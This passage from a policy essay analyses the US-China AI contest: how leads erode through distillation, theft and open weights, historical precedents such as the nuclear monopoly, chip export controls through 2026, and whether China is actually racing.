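Other critics focused on relations with China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* said the timing was "no coincidence". Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper ill-timed and complained that Anthropic should have advocated dialogue. Science and Technology Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and has an obvious interest in looser controls. Salib (2026) raises a more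 serious problem in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He thinks Beijing will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Anthropic expects a large lead to make engagement with China on safety more productive, but if Salib is right, a lead that looks permanent could prevent the most important agreement.

### How a lead erodes

American advances reach China through distillation, espionage, published research, open weights and the movement of staff. Distillation is the cheapest for the follower, which only has to collect answers from a model that the leader has already paid to develop.

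Espionage could close a gap even faster. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, a 2023 article by Schneider and Mittelsteadt, quotes Amodei on whether Anthropic could stop a state that made stealing its weights a top priority: "No. They would succeed." Parrack thinks frontier labs are still not on track to secure themselves against a state, and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight.

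Published research spreads methods for building and running AI models at lower cost. Abiri reports that using a model of a given ability cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) in late 2022 and $0.07 within two years. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. He also cites DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's o1 model in early 2025 with a reported $6 million of training, although its full development costs were probably much higher. These savings weaken the idea that high costs will shut rivals out. But the leader can use the same methods, and a rival that cheaply copies last year's best model is still behind, so the savings don't close the gap on their own.

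Competitors don't even need to copy a model if its weights are released openly. According to Abiri, developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly in 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022. Some researchers favor open releases. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who thinks everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Open releases also weaken an American lead in the market, because customers can get a slightly worse model for almost nothing.

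People also carry knowledge with them when they move. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China. Abiri notes that confidentiality agreements can protect particular secrets, but not an employee's general skill and sense of what works. Schneider and Mittelsteadt mention that Amodei himself entered the field at a Chinese company's laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area.

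Abiri concludes that advantages in AI last months, not decades. His main evidence is that the top American model's lead on a public leaderboard shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Percentages exaggerate how fast the lead shrank, but even estimates of the lead in months give no sign that it would last without constant renewal.

A lead in hardware erodes more slowly. Schneider and Mittelsteadt explain that a rival can learn an algorithm by reading about it but cannot build an aircraft from a blueprint alone. In 2023 they predicted that China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the average Huawei chip in 2026 has about 15% of the computing power of the average Nvidia chip. Schneider and Mittelsteadt's distinction between software and manufacturing was a better guide than their forecast, and it suggests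 that if any part of the American lead can last, it is the part that depends on manufacturing.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

In this debate, "diffusion" can mean a technology's spread to rival countries, which erodes a lead, or its spread through a country's own economy, which is how the country benefits from it. Ding's theory is about the second kind.

Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use but which need many other changes before they bring large benefits. He thinks the large gains come some time after the invention, when ordinary firms across the economy learn to use it, whereas a common view is that the inventing country gains the most power. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote his account of how electricity took more than five decades to transform manufacturing productivity. Factories had to change their layout, workers had to learn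 new skills, and engineers had to develop the steam turbine so that utilities could supply electricity from central stations. The country that makes these adjustments fastest grows faster than its rivals for a long time and becomes more powerful as a result.

His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* supports this with cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In the late nineteenth century, for instance, Germany led in chemical inventions, but the United States trained more chemical engineers and applied European discoveries in more industries.

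Ding applies the theory to China. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he described China as "a fast follower" in AI, and he told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. In ChinAI, he gives the example of cloud computing, where China has strong suppliers such as Alibaba, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate.

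If Ding is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters very little, because it will disappear long before most firms learn to use the models. But policies made now could still matter for decades, because schools that train many competent engineers and firms that know how to reorganise their work are hard for a rival to copy quickly.

The theory does not imply any particular level of regulation. Schneider and Mittelsteadt accept it and conclude that regulators should avoid licensing AI, because licences raise prices and slow adoption. Supporters of light rules would like that conclusion, but Schneider and Mittelsteadt also want the government to invest in AI safety, partly to prevent a public backlash that would slow adoption even more.

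Ding (2023) limited the theory's scope, telling the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony was about economic growth and had "less bearing" on other ways that AI could affect national security. His research found that electricity also took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. But some uses of AI do not need a whole army or economy to reorganise. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025, and an attacker could benefit just as quickly.

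AI might also do some of the work of adopting AI. In response, Ding cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redesign their jobs around supervising AI agents. Ding asks how long such changes would take across a whole economy. The question is fair, but the changes would take less time if agents could clean up their own output.

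### A worked illustration

The arithmetic below shows what must be true for a choice made now to matter in ten years. It uses invented rates for illustration, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a policy adds 12 months to the American lead. Each year, a share *e* of that gain erodes, while feedback from compute and AI research adds a share *f*. After *n* years, the remaining gain is 12 × (1 + *f* − *e*)ⁿ months.

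| Years | Half erodes, no feedback | Half erodes, feedback adds 40% | Half erodes, feedback adds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4.2 | 31.1 |

Without feedback, the gain shrinks to about nine hours after ten years. With 40% feedback it shrinks to about four months, and with 60% it grows to about 31 months. The size of the original gain matters much less than whether feedback (*f*) exceeds erosion (*e*). A choice made now therefore matters for decades only if feedback exceeds erosion, or if the country converts its lead into something that does not erode. Without feedback, it would have to do so within the first two or three years.

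A lead can also look permanent when it is not. If the United States had a 12-month lead, and each year lost half of it but gained another 6 months, the lead would stay at 12 months for as long as the gains continued. If the gains stopped, it would fall to 6 months within a year. The roughly constant Chinese lag since 2023 fits this pattern, or one in which feedback and erosion happen to cancel out, but it does not yet fit a lead that grows through feedback.

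### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviets from Los Alamos, and their device closely followed it. The US government had also published a general account of its bomb project in August 1945. Knowledge of the design therefore spread quickly, and the Soviet Union spent much of the four years finding uranium and building reactors and factories.

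The United States failed to turn its nuclear monopoly into lasting control. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union refused. Two years later Stalin blockaded West Berlin, even though only the Americans had the bomb. American stockpiles were still small, and Washington never adopted a policy of attacking first to keep its monopoly.

This is a strong example of a lead that eroded quickly and was hard to exploit. It is weaker evidence about feedback, because owning a nuclear bomb does not make a country much faster at inventing the next weapon, whereas a good AI model may well help to build its successor. People who believe AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage would add that the bombs of 1949 could not disarm an opponent, and that future AI might.

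### American and Japanese chipmaking in the 1980s

Chipmaking does have feedback, because a company that makes more chips learns to make fewer faulty ones, which lowers its costs and wins it more orders. American companies pioneered the main kind of computer memory chip and dominated the market in the 1970s. But by the mid-1980s Japanese companies had taken most of it, and Intel gave up making memory in 1985. Japan then overtook the United States in total chip sales, and many Americans feared the loss would be permanent.

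Japan's lead in semiconductors lasted less than a decade. The United States negotiated a trade agreement with Japan in 1986 and soon afterwards helped to fund Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. By 1993 the United States again had the largest share of the world market. Government policy was probably only part of the reason. South Korean companies undercut the Japanese in memory, while American companies did well in processors and chip design, which personal computers had made more valuable. Schneider and Mittelsteadt emphasise that the United States trained and attracted more hardware and software engineers, which let computing spread through the economy.

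The advantages of experience did not preserve the American lead in memory chips or the Japanese lead that replaced it. New competitors entered, and the most valuable product changed. Today's lead in AI chips could end the same way if a different kind of hardware became more important. Yet some leads in the chip industry last much longer. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Anthropic cites China's lack of these machines as a main reason China cannot catch up.

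### The internet laws of the 1990s

Opponents of AI regulation, including Senator Ted Cruz, often cite American internet policy in the 1990s as a precedent. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from most liability for what their users post. In 1997 the Clinton administration told agencies to avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce, and the next year Congress temporarily banned new taxes on internet access. American internet companies came to lead most of the world, and many still do nearly thirty years later.

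Of the three cases, this one best supports the claim that an early lead can last for decades. The feedback was strong because people join a social network or marketplace that other people already use, so each new user makes it harder for a rival to start. It is less clear that light rules produced the lead. The United States also had large venture capital funds, leading research universities and a huge market with a common language. The European Union gave websites a narrower shield from liability in 2000 and did not get companies of the same size.

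China shows that a government can also break an early lead. Beijing blocked many American services, and Chinese companies such as Tencent grew very large under much heavier state control than their American rivals. Later, Chinese-owned TikTok won a huge American audience despite American social networks' head start.

Users may be able to switch between AI models more easily. A person gains little from other people using the same chatbot, although its developer may learn from them. As long as a company like Perplexity can offer American and Chinese models side by side, the precedent applies better to the cloud services and chips that run the models than to the models themselves.

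## Which policy choices could change the lead

The part of the American lead most likely to last depends on manufacturing, and export controls are the main policy that protects it. The US government can also make American models harder to copy, speed up the building of power plants and data centres, admit more foreign researchers, fund more research, promote American AI abroad, and encourage businesses and agencies at home to use it.

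Export controls slow Chinese developers, and so do measures against copying. Electricity, immigration and research funding mostly help American developers. AI exports and adoption have little direct effect on whose models are better, but they help determine which country gains money and power from AI, and some of that money pays for the next models.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rules covered the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best AI chips. Nvidia soon designed versions that fell just outside the rules. It cut the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rules to cover these versions,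 partly by limiting a chip's "total processing performance", and Nvidia responded with a much weaker chip, the H20.

To calculate total processing performance, the Bureau takes the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. The H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, scores far higher than the H20:

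- H200: about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H20: about 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400

That fits the estimate in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the H20 is six times less powerful. But the score leaves out memory, and the H20 has enough fast memory to run trained models well.

In 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines, and restricted sales to another 140 Chinese entities. In its last week it issued the AI Diffusion Rule to stop China from getting computing power through other countries. The United States and 18 close partners needed no licences. The rule capped how much computing power most other countries could buy, and licence applications for China would still be denied by default. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

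The Trump administration tightened and then loosened export controls in 2025. It began requiring licences for the H20 chip in April, then approved sales in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. In July it dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. Some former officials objected that the United States had previously refused to bargain over such controls. The episode also showed that China could pressure the United States into loosening its controls by restricting magnet exports.

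### The H200 sales and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the US government received a 25% cut. Huawei's best chips have only 60% to 70% of the H200's capability, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials would now judge applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. To qualify, the exporter has to certify several things:

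- It will ship China no more than half as many of the chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- The buyer will screen its customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment.

The volume limit is fairly loose. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send China 500,000, which would have more than half the computing power of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese company could get H200s more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

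Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its 25% as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, a problem the Congressional Research Service had raised about the H20 deal, and the tariff may have been a way around it.

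By 24 February Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips but had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

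At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 H200s. That is more than a third of Huawei's quarterly production, as estimated by Epoch AI, but less than 3% of the three million H200s in McGuire's calculation. The licensed sales gave Chinese labs real help but were far too small to close the compute gap.

### The chip measures in the defence bill

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists three export-control bills inside it:

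1. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months.
2. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, to catch smugglers.
3. The MATCH Act would push allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

The US House defense bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

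The ban on Blackwell chips is the most prominent measure, but it may change the least at first. Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, and the January rule already presumes denial for chips above its limits. The ban would mainly stop the president from approving such sales during the 18 months.

The remote-access requirement could matter more, because Chinese companies already train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic notes that the House passed a separate bill on remote access in January by 369 votes to 22, but that the Senate had not passed it as of May. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that Congress had softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical machines that companies can currently export to China.

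In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got a similar measure, the AI Overwatch Act, into the Senate's version of that year's bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing condemned the US chip curbs that month as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

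The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats were mainly objecting to the war in Iran, so the close vote is weak evidence of members' views on chips.

Support for the chip measures grew in early December, when senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, helped to smuggle chips to China, which the company denies. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and led the hearing, had signed off on the measures beforehand, according to The Business Times. He had never signalled support for them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass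 a Clean NDAA* that chip restrictions would harm the American AI chip industry and that Congress should pass the defence bill without them. As of 9 December, the House had not voted on the final text.

### Evidence that chip controls hold China back

Some of the best evidence on export controls comes from Chinese companies. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese labs who call the shortage of compute a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Smuggling is further evidence of a shortage, because buyers would not pay smugglers and risk prosecution for chips they could easily replace at home.

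The controls on equipment also make advanced chips harder to produce in China. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese chipmakers cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines. To make advanced chips, they have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of each usable one.

But Chinese labs would probably have less compute than American labs even if Washington lifted every control, because they have less money. Chan points out that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

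Nobody has measured how many months the controls add to the US lead. A rough estimate can start from Parrack's figures, in which research speed rises with about the square root of compute, and from the assumption that Chinese labs would have twice as much compute without the controls.

- Research speed: √2 ≈ 1.4 times the present speed
- Research done in a year: 12 × 1.4 ≈ 17 months' worth at the present speed
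- Gain from lifting the controls: about 5 months for each year without them

The real figure is probably lower, since the American lead has not grown as we would expect from this reasoning. Chinese labs make up for some of the compute they lack by copying and by using their chips more efficiently, so extra chips might replace some of that effort instead of adding to it.

### Evidence that the controls backfire

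Critics worry most that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%, according to figures Chan cites. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a government bans the leading seller, the remaining sellers' share will rise even if they make no more chips than before.

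Production plans are better evidence. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, plans to deliver 500,000 of its own. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase production of advanced wafers (the silicon discs they cut into chips) fivefold within one or two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

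Sources disagree about how much the export controls drove China's push to build its own chip industry. Anthropic argues that Beijing began its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and the Congressional Research Service traces China's goal of a world-leading chip industry by 2030 to a 2014 policy. Chan replies that the controls turned an old ambition into an urgent national effort.

Chan is clearly right in one respect, because the controls have brought Chinese chipmakers customers that government subsidies alone had not won. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's chips and had little reason to put up with Huawei's. Now they work with Huawei and Cambricon to make Chinese software and hardware run well together.

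This has not yet cancelled out the benefit to the United States, since Huawei still makes only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Whether it eventually does depends largely on China's access to chipmaking equipment. A country could sell China chips to keep it dependent while denying it the machines to make its own, or deny it both. Selling the machines while banning the chips would make the least sense, because China would have both the motive and the means to replace American suppliers.

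The controls also cost American companies money. China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 licence requirement began. Huang has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". The loss now looks bearable for Nvidia, because the $2.4 billion of licensed sales was about 2% of its revenue for the quarter. Equipment makers have more at stake, since China accounted for more than a third of 2024 sales at Applied Materials, Lam Research and ASML.

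How much influence the United States loses through export controls is harder to judge. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that the Diffusion Rule put many allies in the restricted second tier and pushed them to look for alternatives to American technology. This is a good objection to limits on friendly countries but a weaker one to limits on China, and the Diffusion Rule is no longer in force. The MATCH Act could revive the problem because it presses allies to give up sales of their own.

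Chip controls start to work within months, as labs plan new data centres, but China keeps the chips it already has. Controls on chipmaking equipment take several years to work because existing machines keep running, which is why Anthropic also wants to restrict servicing of those machines. A president can lift either kind of control very quickly, but restoring it would not recover the chips sold in the meantime or erase what Chinese engineers know about building their own.

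### Distillation and theft

Measures against distillation take effect fastest, because American labs can close a suspicious account within days. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now share information about distillation campaigns. The White House has published a memo on the problem, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic also wants Congress to state clearly that distillation without permission is illegal.

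Enforcement is difficult because Chinese labs can spread their requests over many accounts that hide where the requests come from. If American labs relaxed their defences, the copying could resume almost at once.

Anthropic thinks that curbing distillation could "materially extend" the lead. Chan thinks distillation improves models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese labs' published papers show real innovation. Neither estimates the effect in months. Chip controls may also help curb distillation, because a lab still needs compute to train a model on the answers it has collected from another model.

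Theft of model weights is less common, as far as anyone knows, but could do far more damage. Better security adds nothing to the lead when no one tries to steal the weights, but it could preserve most of the lead if someone does. It has to be in place before the attempt, and strong protection against a state would probably take years to build.

### Electricity and data centres

American companies have plenty of chips but sometimes struggle to power them, while China has ample power but too few chips. Chan cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 9% of national demand. That is an average of 49 gigawatts. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80% of it was solar and wind, but even if those plants ran at only 15% of capacity on average, they would supply about 65 gigawatts.

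Cheap power also helps China compensate for weaker chips. Huawei connects hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity than an American system of similar performance.

Chan recommends faster permits, more staff to process requests for grid connections, and more production of transformers and transmission equipment. Faster permits help only if the other two changes happen as well. American power projects finished in 2023 had typically waited almost five years after requesting a connection. Companies can avoid some of the delay by generating power on site or building data centres abroad.

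The shortage would have to be severe to change the capability lead much. If it kept 10% of a lab's chips idle, research would slow by about 5% under the square-root rule, or a little over half a month each year. With 30% idle, the loss would be about two months a year. New power plants would be the most durable of these investments, since they run for decades whatever a later government decides.

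### Researchers from abroad

Immigration policy can affect both countries at once. If a researcher trained in Beijing takes a job in San Francisco, the American lab gains someone whom a Chinese lab might have hired. Chan reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States have so far stayed. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that, of 100 top Chinese AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

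Visa rules can change hiring within months. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. A rich AI lab can pay that for a star researcher, but a university or a small company may be unable to. Restrictions on foreign students take longer to affect hiring, because a doctorate lasts five years or more.

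A later president could reverse tighter immigration rules in a day, but the people who had settled elsewhere might not come back. No one has a good estimate of how many months immigration adds to the US lead. The effect could be large because a small number of researchers produce many of the important ideas, but for the same reason an average would be a poor measure of it. Immigration also carries a risk of espionage, which supporters of tighter rules would weigh against the gains.

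### Research funding and the Genesis Mission

In the summer of 2026, both parties used the rivalry with China to argue about federal science budgets. At a House hearing on 30 June, the Democrat Kathy Castor said that the administration had cancelled or frozen more than 7,800 research grants while China had overtaken the United States in total research spending. She added that scientists were leaving the country (Magnier, 2026, *US must innovate faster to counter China’s tech rise, lawmakers told*).

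In late July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the administration before the House science committee. He called the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, "the crown jewel of American AI for science". More than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), a news-agency report. Babin, the committee's chairman, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority "and is spending accordingly".

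Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that uncertain funding, changes to grants and falling graduate admissions were "decimating the US research enterprise" while China recruited American researchers. Other Democrats objected to proposed cuts at the National Science Foundation and accused the administration of political interference in grants. Kratsios denied that the White House took part in decisions on individual grants.

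The two sides were partly talking about different things. The Genesis Mission pays for AI that helps with other sciences, so it may do more for medicine or energy than for the next frontier model. The 7,800 grants covered many fields, and most of them probably had nothing to do with AI. An administration can expand one programme while damaging the wider research system, and the figures from the hearings don't show which effect is larger.

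Neither would change the capability lead quickly. The four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 130 times what the agencies have committed to Genesis. Federal money matters more for work that companies neglect. Chan says companies now publish less of their best research and university researchers lack the compute to do comparable work. He wants a larger national programme to supply that compute.

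The main risk from cuts is probably a shortage of trained people. A university that admits fewer doctoral students in 2026 will produce fewer researchers in the early 2030s, and restoring its budget in 2029 would not fill the gap for several more years.

### AI exports and adoption

Trump promised in his action plan to export the full set of American chips, models and software to allied countries. Such deals can take effect within a year or two, when a foreign data centre opens. They earn American developers money, and customers that install American hardware are likely to keep it for several years. But the deals also use chips that American labs might want, and without checks, Chinese companies might rent those chips.

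R Street and Chan want the United States to support more open-weight models because Chinese ones have become so popular. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Better American open models could win back some of these users, but Chinese labs could download them too, so the policy might increase America's market share while shrinking its capability lead.

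Domestic adoption affects that lead the least. Agencies can buy AI tools fairly quickly, but the government cannot order private companies to reorganise around them. China is trying to push adoption through its AI Plus initiative, which covers manufacturing, health care, education and government services. Chan thinks the country that best turns AI into broad economic gains will win in the long run, a view close to Ding's. If they are right, adoption may matter most for national power even though it does almost nothing to improve the best model.

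### The levers compared

The table ranks each policy from 1 to 8 on speed, size and difficulty of reversal. For speed, 1 means the policy would take effect soonest. For size, it means the largest likely effect on the capability lead over the next five years. For difficulty of reversal, it means the effects would last longest if Washington dropped the policy. The ranks are judgements, and those for size are the least certain.

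Chip controls and measures against copying act fastest and could widen the lead within a year, but their effects also fade fastest, and they have to be renewed constantly as Chinese companies find ways round them. Policies from 2026 on power plants, researchers and adoption are more likely to still matter in 2046, although it is hard to show how much any of these would add to the lead.

| Lever | Speed | Size | Difficulty of reversal | Evidence on size |
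|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 2 (months to a year) | 1 (perhaps a few months of lead per year) | 7 | Moderate, but the figure in months rests on a rule of thumb |
| Equipment controls | 6 (several years) | 2 | 5 | Good on factory problems, thin on months of lead |
| Electricity and permits | 5 (one to five years) | 3 (up to about two months per year in a severe shortage) | 1 | Good on power supply, thin on months of lead |
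| Measures against distillation and theft | 1 (days to months for distillation, years for strong security) | 4 (much larger if they prevent a major theft) | 8 | Thin and disputed |
| Immigration of researchers | 3 (months for hiring, years for students) | 5 | 4 | Thin |
| Federal research funding | 8 (five years or more) | 6 | 3 | Thin |
| AI exports | 4 (one to three years) | 7 | 6 | Thin |
| Adoption at home | 7 (years to decades) | 8 (possibly first for economic power) | 2 | Thin |

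## What the word race assumes, and whether China is racing

Chip controls, power plants and visas can all change the size of the US lead over China in AI. Judging them mainly by their effect on that lead makes sense if the two countries are in a race. The race argument also requires that China is racing and would continue to race if the United States offered to slow down.

### What makes a contest a race

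A race in the ordinary sense meets four conditions: the competitors want the same thing, it is clear when one of them has got it, most of the prize goes to whoever gets there first, and the competitors know they are competing.

The contest to put people on the Moon came close to meeting all four. President Kennedy named the goal in May 1961, and a landing would be unmistakable. But the Soviet leadership did not approve its own landing programme until August 1964, so for three years the United States was racing towards a goal that its rival had not formally adopted.

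People also use the word for contests that meet fewer of the conditions.

| Contest | Same goal? | Finish line? | Does the winner take most of the prize? | Do rivals know they are competing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, such as the one to the Moon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not from the start |
| Arms race | Each wants to be at least as strong as the other | No | No, and both may end up poorer and less safe | Yes |
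| Commercial contest, such as the one in smartphones | Both want customers | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Open-ended rivalry between powers | Only in part | No | No | Yes, though they may disagree about what matters |

Policy should depend on which kind of contest the United States and China are in. In a race with a finish line, a competitor delayed by a month just before the end can lose everything, while a phone company that releases a product a month late loses some sales. Two countries in an arms race can both gain by agreeing to stop, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their missiles in 1972.

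### How well AI fits

The two countries' goals only partly overlap. The leading American labs and several Chinese labs want to build AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but the Chinese government's published targets are mostly about using AI throughout the economy and making the chips in China.

A finish line is harder to identify. Anthropic urges the United States to secure a lead, but it rejects the idea of a finish line and expects the contest to continue. AGI would be a poor finish line because developers define it differently and models pass human level at some tasks years before they do at others.

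The best candidate for a finish line is the point at which AI systems do most of the work of AI research, because each system might then help build a better one and the leader could become impossible to catch. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters also assume that the winner can control the system it builds. People who expect humans to lose control of such a system agree with much of the forecast, but they think that whoever reaches that point first may lose along with everyone else.

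Whether the winner would take most of the prize depends on the same feedback. The gap between American and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant so far, which gives no sign of that feedback.

The US and Chinese governments know that they are competing in technology, but it is much less clear that Beijing believes it is competing to build superintelligence first.

Ryan Hass, a China specialist who contributed to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, expects the two countries to run "side-by-side", with neither gaining a decisive edge. He objects that the race framing assumes the United States can control, or at least heavily influence, how fast China progresses. This is fair criticism of people who expect export controls to stop China, but a country can be in a race without being able to slow its opponent.

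US-China competition in AI currently looks most like a commercial contest within an open-ended rivalry, with an arms race in some military uses. It would become a race in the full sense if the threshold in AI research exists and both countries are trying to reach it.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence began as a largely Western story. American companies and officials described China as a competitor before there was good evidence that it had entered the race.

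In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He mainly disputes the claim that two countries are already racing towards that point.

In its 2017 plan, China cited first-mover advantage and set a date for leading the world in AI, well before most of the American documents that call for a race. This is strong evidence that the rivalry over AI was never purely a Western invention. It is weaker evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, because the plan's targets were largely for the size of the AI industry.

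A second reply is that China's aims could change quickly. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, thinks China has "a clear path to putting up a very serious fight" once the Communist Party mobilises for AGI. If he is right, and the United States waits for proof that China is racing, that proof might come too late. But the risk that the Party will mobilise is also a reason for the United States to avoid giving it grounds to do so.

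The third reply is that it doesn't matter who started the story. Even if Americans invented the race in 2023, Chinese leaders may have come to believe in it by 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh's history can be correct without showing whether China is racing now. Answering that requires evidence about what China is currently doing.

### What China is trying to do

Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, argues that China is racing. He quotes Xi Jinping on "the front line and main battlefield of international competition" and describes AI as the main part of what Xi calls the "new productive forces". The battlefield remark comes from a June 2024 address on science and technology in general, in which Xi also admitted that China was short of original innovation and top scientists. The remark shows that Xi sees technology as a contest between powers, but it does not mention a race to AGI.

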